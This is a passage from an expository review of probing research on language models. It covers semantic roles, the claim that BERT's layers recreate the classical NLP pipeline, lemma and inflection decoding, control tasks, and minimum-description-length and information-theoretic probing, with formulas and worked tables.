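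Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also asked models whether participants in ordinary sentences acted on purpose or changed state. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time about purpose and 61% about change of state, compared with 50% for guessing. T0's answers on "told" had looked sensitive to roles, but it was right only 60% of the time about purpose and was not above chance on change of state. A model can thus answer questions about agents and patients without using that knowledge to work out who calls, and it may be able to work out who calls even if it answers those questions poorly.

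### Sentences that give no hint of the agent

Prompts like these also test whether a model understands the question and terms such as "agent." For that reason, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states instead in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They used reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the agent, as psychologists do when testing people. According to *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024), one earlier study found that sentence probabilities computed at individual layers were not sensitive to role reversals.

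Denning and colleagues compared each of 94 active sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author," with a passive sentence that keeps the roles, "The author was saved by the lawyer," and an active sentence that swaps them, "The author saved the lawyer." In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the vector for the original sentence was closer to that of the sentence with swapped roles than to that of the passive. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

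This shows that syntax has more influence than roles on the vector as a whole, but a few dimensions could still encode the roles. To look for such dimensions, the team wrote 1,200 sentences with 12 structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." They trained a linear classifier on ten of the structures to tell whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, then tested it on the other two. Since the structures varied so much, no single rule based on word order could solve the task.

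Most accuracies were below 60%, and chance was 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the team held out. BERT's attention heads did much better. The weights between the main words in one layer 11 head were enough to classify 79% of pairs correctly. Verbs gave more weight to agents than to patients in most structures, regardless of their grammatical positions.

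These results are compatible with the high edge-probing scores because the tests differed. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe the vectors of a predicate and a phrase from ordinary text, whereas Denning and colleagues mainly used a single vector for the whole sentence, removed the clues from typical participants and tested on unfamiliar structures. Role information in the vectors of individual words may be weak in a sentence's final vector or hard to extract from it. But the drop also suggests that part of the earlier success came from clues that reversible sentences lack. The attention result is the best evidence here that a model encodes roles as distinct from word order, although it comes from BERT alone and does not show that BERT's predictions depend on that head.

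### Roles and positions in larger models

In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (2025), Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas looked for the components that produce words suited to a semantic role. They compared the prompts "The courier delivered the package to the," which a model might continue with "office," and "The courier delivered the package with the," where "truck" is more suitable. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the right continuation. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the resulting circuits had 31 to 36 components, and 20 of these accounted for about 90% of the estimated effect.

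The circuits for different roles overlapped little, which suggests that the model handles the roles separately. But the eight roles in the study did not include agent or patient, and a preposition marked the role in each sentence. A model that had learned only which nouns tend to follow "to the" and "with the" after "delivered" could show the same contrast.

The strongest recent evidence concerns grammatical positions. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the problem that adding up word vectors loses their order, so that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. One solution is to give each position its own vector and to multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its position's vector. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject position is (1,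 0) and the object position is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for the words and the columns for the positions, so the first matrix has cats as the subject and the second has dogs. In general, with $f_i$ for a word's vector, $r_i$ for its position's vector and $\otimes$ for this kind of multiplication, the representation is

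$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ convert the result into a vector of the size the model uses.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the vectors of seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing a model's own vectors with the equation's output left its behavior largely unchanged. They could also edit the structure. For example, after they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer," the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer." These interventions are evidence that the model uses this information.

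The equation also worked for new combinations of words and positions. The researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still gave good approximations for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The models therefore seem to combine words and positions systematically, without a separate code for each familiar pairing. This makes it unlikely that they depend only on typical participants and suggests that they can represent "the child bit the dog" as readily as the more common "the dog bit the child".

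Subject and object are grammatical positions that coincide with agent and patient in active sentences. In the passive sentence "The lawyer was helped by the doctor," however, the lawyer is the subject and the doctor is the agent. To show that a model uses semantic roles, researchers would need an edit that changes who helped whom in both the active and the passive version.

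## Do transformer layers repeat the steps of the classical pipeline?

On average across many sentences, probes recover parts of speech from earlier layers of BERT than parses, and parses from earlier layers than coreference. The classical pipeline has its steps in the same order. But individual sentences may not follow this order, and it does not show that BERT builds each step on the one before.

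Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) started this debate with *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Using edge probing, which labels spans of text from their vectors alone, they reported that the regions of BERT responsible for each step appear in the expected order: tagging, parsing, entity recognition, semantic roles, then coreference.

### Two measures of where a task happens

The researchers located each task in two ways. For the first, they gave the probe a weighted average of a word's hidden states across all layers,

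$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)},$$

where layer 0 holds the word vectors that enter the network and the weights $s_\ell$ add up to one. Training adjusts these weights and the scale $\gamma$ along with the rest of the probe, so layers that help with the task should end up with larger weights. The center of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell.$$

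For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first used layer 0 alone, the next used layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full network. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe that has layers 0 to $\ell$, the expected layer is

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}.$$

Each layer counts in proportion to the improvement it brings. Take a model with four layers and these invented numbers.

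| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight for tagging | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tagging accuracy with layers up to this one (%) | 76 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Role accuracy with layers up to this one (%) | 52 | 60 | 80 | 88 | 92 |

Tagging accuracy rises by 12, 4, 2 and 2 points, 20 in all, so its expected layer is

$$\frac{12 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 4}{20} = 1.7.$$

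The same calculation gives 2.2 for roles. The center of gravity for tagging is 1.9.

The center of gravity describes the mixture of layers, including layer 0, that worked best on the training data. The expected layer is based on test scores and excludes what the word vectors can already do alone, which here is to get 76% of the tags right.

For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the results were as follows.

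| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Phrase labels | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependency relations | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

Both measures put parts of speech first and coreference after the other steps of the pipeline. The order in between is less clear. Entities come before dependency relations, and the centers of gravity for the four middle tasks lie within 0.7 of a layer of each other. Proto-roles, the finer properties such as acting on purpose, come last by one measure and second by the other. A probe that weighted all 25 sets of vectors equally would have a center of gravity of 12, so a value near 12 may mean only that the weights are spread out. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found spread-out weights for proto-roles and concluded that BERT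 localizes syntax more than meaning.

### "Smoked Toronto"

They also followed the probes' predictions for single sentences from layer to layer. One sentence, about baseball, begins "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs." In the early layers, the entity probe labels "Toronto" as a place. The role probe then identifies Toronto as the one that got "smoked," or beaten. After that, the entity probe's label changes to organization, which is correct because "Toronto" here means the team.

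In the classical pipeline, entity recognition would have finished before role labeling began, so the mistake would have stayed. Tenney, Das and Pavlick interpret the example as higher-level information revising a lower-level decision, and they report that this happens often. The timing fits their interpretation, but the experiment shows only that two separate probes changed their predictions one after the other. The word "playoffs" could have changed the entity label independently of the role.

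The paper qualifies the claim in its title, reporting that the pipeline order holds in the aggregate but that BERT can resolve individual examples out of order. It also notes that the expected layer is not a true expectation, because F1 is not an average over examples.

### The same tasks in other models

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the order holds outside English. They probed a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one trained on 104 languages, using tagging, dependency parsing, entity recognition and coreference on Dutch texts. Both models showed roughly the pipeline order, but the multilingual model's most informative layers always came earlier than the Dutch model's. For most tasks the mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 of 12 and then declined. The researchers suggest that the last layers turn general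 representations back into specific word pieces, since BERT is trained to output those.

Some of these positions are based on very small differences in accuracy. Across all the probes, accuracy on entities ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, so where entity recognition appears to happen depends on about one point of improvement. Accuracy on coreference varied more widely, from 63.0% to 72.9%.

De Vries and colleagues then looked more closely at tagging. They trained a separate probe on each set of hidden states in both models, 26 probes in total. All 26 chose the correct tag for 85% of the test words, so only the remaining 1,720 words could show any difference between layers. On these words, different tags followed different paths:

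- Determiners, pronouns and other small, fixed classes improved over about six layers and then mostly leveled off.
- Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the later layers.

Probes on the later layers also made different mistakes. They mistook verbs for determiners less often than probes on the early layers did, but mistook nouns for adjectives much more often. Reporting a single peak layer for tagging leaves out these differences, and de Vries and colleagues recommend combining layers instead of picking the one with the best overall score.

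Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found that mixing weights can be misleading because layers can differ in the length, or norm, of their vectors. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, the probe has to give that layer ten times the weight for it to contribute equally. In XLNet, a model related to BERT, the word vectors are far shorter than the hidden states above them. An earlier study had concluded from a large mixing weight that XLNet relies heavily on its word vectors for coreference, but the weight may only have compensated for their short length. BERT's norms are much more even, so the 2019 results are less vulnerable to this problem, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect them.

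They therefore probed each layer separately and measured how much its hidden states help to compress the correct labels. Suppose someone has to send the labels of $N$ examples, each with $K$ possible values. Without any help this takes $N \log_2 K$ bits. If the receiver also has the hidden states, a probe can predict many of the labels and the message can be shorter. Compression is the ratio

$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}},$$

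where MDL, the minimum description length, is the number of bits needed with the probe's help. In this experiment the probe learned from larger and larger portions of the data, and its errors along the way counted toward the total. A high value of $c$ thus means that a probe can learn the labels accurately from few examples, and a value of 1 means that the hidden states are no help.

When the center of gravity was calculated from compression instead of mixing weights, it fell in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. All three models had 12 layers and similar scores. On semantic roles, for example, edge-probing F1 was 90.9 for BERT, 90.6 for XLNet and 91.7 for ELECTRA. Models can therefore perform about equally well on a task and still hold the information in different layers.

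Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that the training tasks are responsible. BERT and XLNet have to recover words of the text at their last layer, which may displace more abstract information. ELECTRA has to detect which words another network has replaced, which requires information about context up to the last layer. This is plausible but hard to confirm with three models, especially as XLNet also differs from BERT in design. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the inference dataset MNLI, the information usually moved to earlier layers, so its location can change even within one model.

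None of this directly contradicts the order that Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported, since a whole sequence of tasks can shift up or down the layers together. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the order itself. They re-examined the 2019 results and a similar claim by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues that BERT keeps surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They concluded that this separation lacks conclusive empirical support.

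They also introduced a probe called GridLoc, which takes into account the position of each token, the training round and the random seed as well as the layer. A probe starts training from random weights, so the layer where it performs best in a single run might be an accident. A layer's usefulness could also depend on a word's position in the sentence, which an average over all positions would hide. Niu and colleagues report that GridLoc revealed stronger regularities than those between layers. They conclude that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain BERT's linguistic structure, not that BERT lacks such structure.

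### Why an average order is not a sequence of steps

In the invented example, the expected layer was 1.7 for tags and 2.2 for roles. Suppose both rows describe the same 100 words, and that no label becomes wrong after it has been right. Four tags become correct only at layer 3 or 4, while 28 roles that were wrong at layer 0 are correct by layer 2. For any word in both groups, the role is correct at an earlier layer than the tag. There could be anywhere from zero to four such words without changing the averages.

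Even if tags came before roles for every word, this would not show that the roles depend on the tags. The network could compute both from the words in parallel and finish the easier task first. To find out, researchers would have to change the part-of-speech information in an early layer and see whether the parse or the roles in later layers also change.

The order may also reflect how hard the examples are. A word and its neighbors are often enough to determine a part of speech, whereas coreference can link words several sentences apart. If BERT gathers information from nearby words first and from distant ones later, tagging would come before coreference even if its layers did not follow linguistic steps. The expected layer makes tasks still harder to compare because it excludes every example that can be solved from the word vectors alone, and the remaining examples are harder for some tasks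 than for others.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and related models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformers and finds that the field focuses too much on English, BERT, and phenomena that are easy to study, such as parts of speech and agreement.

Li and Subramani (2025) tested a much wider range of models in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. The paper changed between versions, and the accuracy, dimensionality and steering results here come from the one subtitled *Finding Lexical Identity and Inflectional Morphology in Modern Language Models*, which covers 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages. The researchers tested for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The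 table gives the accuracy of their linear probes on English text.

| Model | Lemma: word vectors | Lemma: middle layer | Lemma: last layer | Inflection: word vectors | Inflection: middle layer | Inflection: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 93.9 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 91.5 |
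| Pythia-6.9B | 98.0 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 94.2 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 91.5 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

Inflection can be decoded with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer, while the lemma becomes harder to decode with depth. This decline is much steeper in older models, though Li and Subramani describe the pattern as the same in every model. DeBERTa, a 2021 relative of BERT, loses 60 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B loses fewer than 12. In several newer models, the lemma becomes easier to decode again in the second half of the layers. In Llama, accuracy rises from 79.4% a quarter of the way through the layers to 81.6% three quarters of the way through.

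The other languages showed the same contrast to different degrees. In Turkish, which builds long words from chains of suffixes, lemma accuracy fell from 95% to 25%, while inflection stayed between 85% and 92%. In Russian, lemma accuracy was still 60% to 80% in the last layers.

The accuracy in the early layers also needs to be corrected for memorization. Li and Subramani trained probes on a control task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can only memorize. On Llama's word vectors, the linear probe did as well on these labels as on lemmas. If a vector identifies the word "walked," a probe can memorize its link to "walk," so the probe's success is little evidence of how the model organizes its vocabulary. In the middle layer, the probe scored about 15 points higher on lemmas than on the arbitrary labels, so memorization explains less of the result there.

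Probe accuracy on inflection stays roughly flat across layers, but accuracy on arbitrary labels falls sharply. On Llama's word vectors, the probe predicted inflection with 91% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 87%. At the last layer, it reached 96% on inflection but only 47% on arbitrary labels. The last layer's vectors are therefore much less useful for memorizing individual words and slightly more useful for telling their grammatical forms apart.

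Small nonlinear networks predicted lemmas better than linear probes did, and the paper's abstract concludes that later layers encode the lemma in an increasingly nonlinear way. The control task weakens that conclusion, at least for English. The nonlinear probes were often less selective than the linear ones, which suggests that much of their extra accuracy came from memorization.

### Compressed layers and steering

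Li and Subramani also measured how many independent directions are needed to account for a given share of the variation between hidden states. In some models the number fell gradually with depth. In others, including the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions accounted for most of the variation in the middle layers.

Those layers still hold useful information. The models with this pattern also have a few positions in their vectors with very large values, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3.1 8B, and these values dominate any measure of total variation. A linear probe on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B still predicted inflection with 95.9% accuracy, so the remaining, smaller differences carried that information.

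In the steering experiment, the researchers added a vector to a word's hidden state to push it toward another inflection. With $\mu_i$ for the average hidden state of words with inflection $i$, and $C$ for the set of all inflections, the steering vector was

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C| - 1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mu_j.$$

To steer a word toward the past tense, they added the average past-tense vector and subtracted $\lambda$ times the average of all other inflections. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 on 1,000 test words. In most models, the linear probe's prediction changed 98% to 100% of the time at every layer. The only notable exception was DeBERTa, where steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up. In the other models, the compression in the middle layers had no visible effect on steering.

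These figures describe the probe's predictions, not the models' output, so they don't show that the models use inflection. A linear probe separates inflections partly by the differences between their average hidden states, so adding such a difference to a hidden state will usually change the probe's prediction. With a $\lambda$ of 100, an unchanged prediction would be surprising. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on generated text.

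The final version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, with "Inflectional Features" in its title instead of "Inflectional Morphology." Its abstract emphasizes that inflection settles early in training, while the representation of word identity keeps changing. The earlier version reports, for example, that lemmas in OLMo-2-7B were easier to decode from early training checkpoints than from later ones. The final version concludes that transformers give up some information about word identity in exchange for compact representations that help with prediction.

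The result on inflection is the most relevant to the pipeline claim. A tagger provides information such as tense and number, and probes can already decode both from the word vectors and still decode them at the last layer. The models therefore don't finish this step at some stage and move on. But the study did not include parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so we can't tell from it whether those follow the 2019 order in newer models.

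### How a parse builds up across layers

A single task such as parsing may be spread over many layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines this by combining the expected layer with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The paper divides each dependency tree into a macro-structure, which links the main verb to its direct dependents, and micro-structures, which are the links inside the subject, the object and other phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir," the macro-structure links "caused" to "concert" and "stir." The micro-structures link "The" to "concert" and both "a" and "major" to "stir."

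They then calculated an expected layer for each part, scoring the probe by the share of that part's links it recovered. If the micro-structures come first, the model builds the tree from the bottom up, as some classical parsers do. If the macro-structure comes first, it works from the top down. The two kinds of structure could also develop together.

The team used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types tested, which fits the bottom-up account. In two GPT-2 models, the two kinds of structure had similar expected layers, so transformers do not all assemble a parse in the same order as BERT. The models are not quite comparable, though, because GPT-2's vector for "concert" cannot reflect the verb that follows.

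Distance is another possible explanation for the result in BERT. In the example, the macro links span an average of two positions and the micro links an average of 1.3. Structural probes generally do better on short links, so the order could run from near links to far ones rather than from small phrases to whole clauses. Sentences with long phrases inside the subject, but with the verb right next to the subject's head noun, would help separate the two explanations.

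*Derivational Probing* also tests whether the timing affects BERT's behavior. The researchers made 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids," and checked which version BERT gave the higher probability. They then compared the expected layers in the sentences it got right and wrong. In the failures, the macro-structure tended to form too early in BERT-base, before the links inside the subject had settled, and too late in BERT-large. In one successful example the subject came close to the verb around layer 5, and in one failure only around layer 12.

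The researchers infer that there is an optimal time to connect the subject to the verb, but the evidence is thin. BERT-base failed on only 16 of the 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the failures point in opposite directions in the two models. One of the failures, "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes," has two plural nouns, so mistaking "architects" for the subject would not by itself have led BERT to the wrong verb form. To test the timing, researchers would have to delay or advance the link between subject and verb inside the model and see whether its choice of verb changes.

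## Does a probe read the model or learn the task itself?

A probe can do both at once, and its accuracy does not show how much each contributes. Suppose a sentence can be fully reconstructed from a model's hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough training data, can then learn any task from the hidden states that it could learn from the sentence. In a blog post about the same work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to a camera. Researchers can train a network to recognize objects in a camera's pictures without concluding that the camera has learned to recognize them.

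### Scores from untrained networks

Untrained networks can score nearly as well as trained ones, as Conneau and colleagues found for subject number. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs with LSTMs whose weights and word vectors were all random. The probe, a small network with one hidden layer, predicted each word's part of speech or its supertag, a much more detailed category that specifies what the word can combine with. A sentence's supertags therefore leave few possible parses. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labeled sentences. The table gives accuracy for the first LSTM layer.

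| Task and share of training data | Most common tag for each word (%) | Untrained LSTM (%) | Trained language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all data | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all data | 71.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

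In part-of-speech tagging, a probe trained on all the data is only three points less accurate on the untrained network than on the trained one. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20 points, and the probe on the untrained network does worse than giving each word its most common tag.

Zhang and Bowman propose that an untrained LSTM still mixes the vectors of neighboring words into each hidden state, in a random but consistent way. Given enough examples, a probe can learn to recognize the neighbors and memorize which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbors from its hidden state alone. The probes did better with untrained networks than with any trained one. Since probes still predicted tags better from the trained networks, that advantage must come from something other than a more exact record of the neighbors.

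### Building a control task

An untrained network gives a baseline for what training adds. It does not show how much a probe can memorize from the trained model's own hidden states, which is what Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has five steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word, keeping the overall frequency of each tag about the same as in the real data.
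3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict these random tags, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
5. Subtract that accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

Suppose the draw gives "keys" the tag for adverbs.

| Sentence | Real tag of "keys" | Random tag of "keys" |
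|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet are rusty | noun | adverb |
| She keys in the code | verb | adverb |

Unlike its real tag, a word's random tag does not depend on the sentence. No model can have learned the random tags in advance, so the probe has to identify each word from the model's hidden state and memorize its tag.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding each word's head. They randomly assigned each word a rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. In place of a linear probe, this task uses a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer. The probes' hidden layers have 1,000 units unless otherwise noted.

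| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Finding heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Finding heads | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
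| Finding heads | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control task, so the larger probe mostly gained the ability to memorize. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

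The more powerful probes often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank marks it as singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more powerful probes detect "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combine them into their own category.

Selectivity can change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe tags 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. The first layer is closer to the input words, so the probe may be more accurate there simply because it can identify the words more easily. Hewitt notes in his post that these results leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

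Higher selectivity should be interpreted cautiously, because selectivity also rises when a layer makes words harder to identify, even if its grammatical information has not improved. Selectivity is also less helpful for finding each word's syntactic head. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity on this task, the probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), but the probe with one hidden layer was not (90.5%). They infer that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about syntax trees, but the probe with two hidden layers could also have learned more of the syntax itself.

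### Measuring the effort of learning

Probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the length of a message, which is the method behind Fayyaz and colleagues' compression scores. A sender transmits the correct labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states. They agree in advance on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total length of this online code is

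$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{m=2}^{M} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } m} \log_2 q_{m-1}(y_j \mid h_j).$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of examples in the first block and $M$ the number of blocks. Example $j$ has the hidden state $h_j$ and the label $y_j$, and $q_{m-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $m$. Encoding a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/16 takes four.

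In an invented example, two probes each predict 80 labels of 16 possible kinds. Probe A uses hidden states in which the labels are neatly arranged, and probe B uses hidden states in which they are not. For simplicity, each probe gives the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Labels sent | Probability from A | Bits with A | Probability from B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
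| 1–10 (no probe yet) | 1/16 | 40 | 1/16 | 40 |
| 11–20 | 1/4 | 20 | 1/16 | 40 |
| 21–40 | 1/2 | 20 | 1/8 | 60 |
| 41–80 | 1/2 | 40 | 1/2 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | | 180 |

Suppose both probes get 90% of the last block right. B's code is still 60 bits longer because B needed more examples to reach that accuracy. Measuring only accuracy on the last block would miss this difference.

In their experiments on ELMo, Voita and Titov used the same random tags as Hewitt and Liang and a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in kilobits.

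| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags take a much longer code. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

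They also tried a second kind of code, which includes the number of bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units the probe does not need. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. When trained on the model's layer 1, it kept 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags. The two codes gave similar results, but the online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe.

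Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Encoding the semantic role labels takes 381 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors alone, 365 with an untrained network on top of them, and 212 with ELMo's trained first layer. For part-of-speech labels, however, the untrained network saves 168 kilobits, compared with 270 for the trained layer. Much of the benefit of context for part-of-speech tagging therefore comes from mixing in the neighboring words, even with untrained weights.

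### Is the strongest probe the best one?

Control tasks and code lengths both count it against a result if the probe needed a lot of capacity or data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this approach. Let $T$ be a property such as a part of speech, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the model's hidden states. The mutual information between $T$ and $R$ is the number of bits by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$:

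$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

The model computes $R$ from $S$, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

If the hidden states are lossless, the two sides are equal, for a trained network and an untrained one alike.

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, so researchers estimate it with a probe. The probe's average cost in bits per label is its cross-entropy,

$$H(p, q) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

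where $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the labels and $q$ for the probe's. The last term measures how far apart they are and is never negative. Every probe therefore underestimates the information in the hidden states, and the one with the lowest cross-entropy comes closest to the truth. If the aim is to measure information, there is no reason to use a weak probe. Nor is there any difference, on this view, between extracting linguistic structure and learning the task.

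To put the result in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare the hidden states with a degraded version of them, $c(R)$, in which every occurrence of a word has the same vector. The difference is the gain from context:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

Suppose "keys" is a noun three quarters of the time and a verb otherwise. The fixed vector for "keys" leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech. If the sentence always determines the part of speech and the hidden states preserve the sentence, the gain for this word is 0.81 bits. In practice, researchers estimate the gain by subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe on the hidden states from that of a probe on the fixed vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, point out that the error of this estimate is small when both probes are about equally close to the true probabilities.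 If the probe on the hidden states fits worse than the probe on the fixed vectors, the estimated gain is too low.

If the hidden states preserve all the information in the sentence, though, the gain depends only on how much a word's context helps determine its part of speech in English. The gain is then the same for every such model, so it cannot explain why a trained network is more useful than an untrained one.

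The main reply is that information matters only if someone can extract it. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but not for a reader without the key. Yilun Xu and colleagues made this precise in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a family of allowed predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define usable information as

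$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy any predictor in the family can reach from $R$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without $R$.

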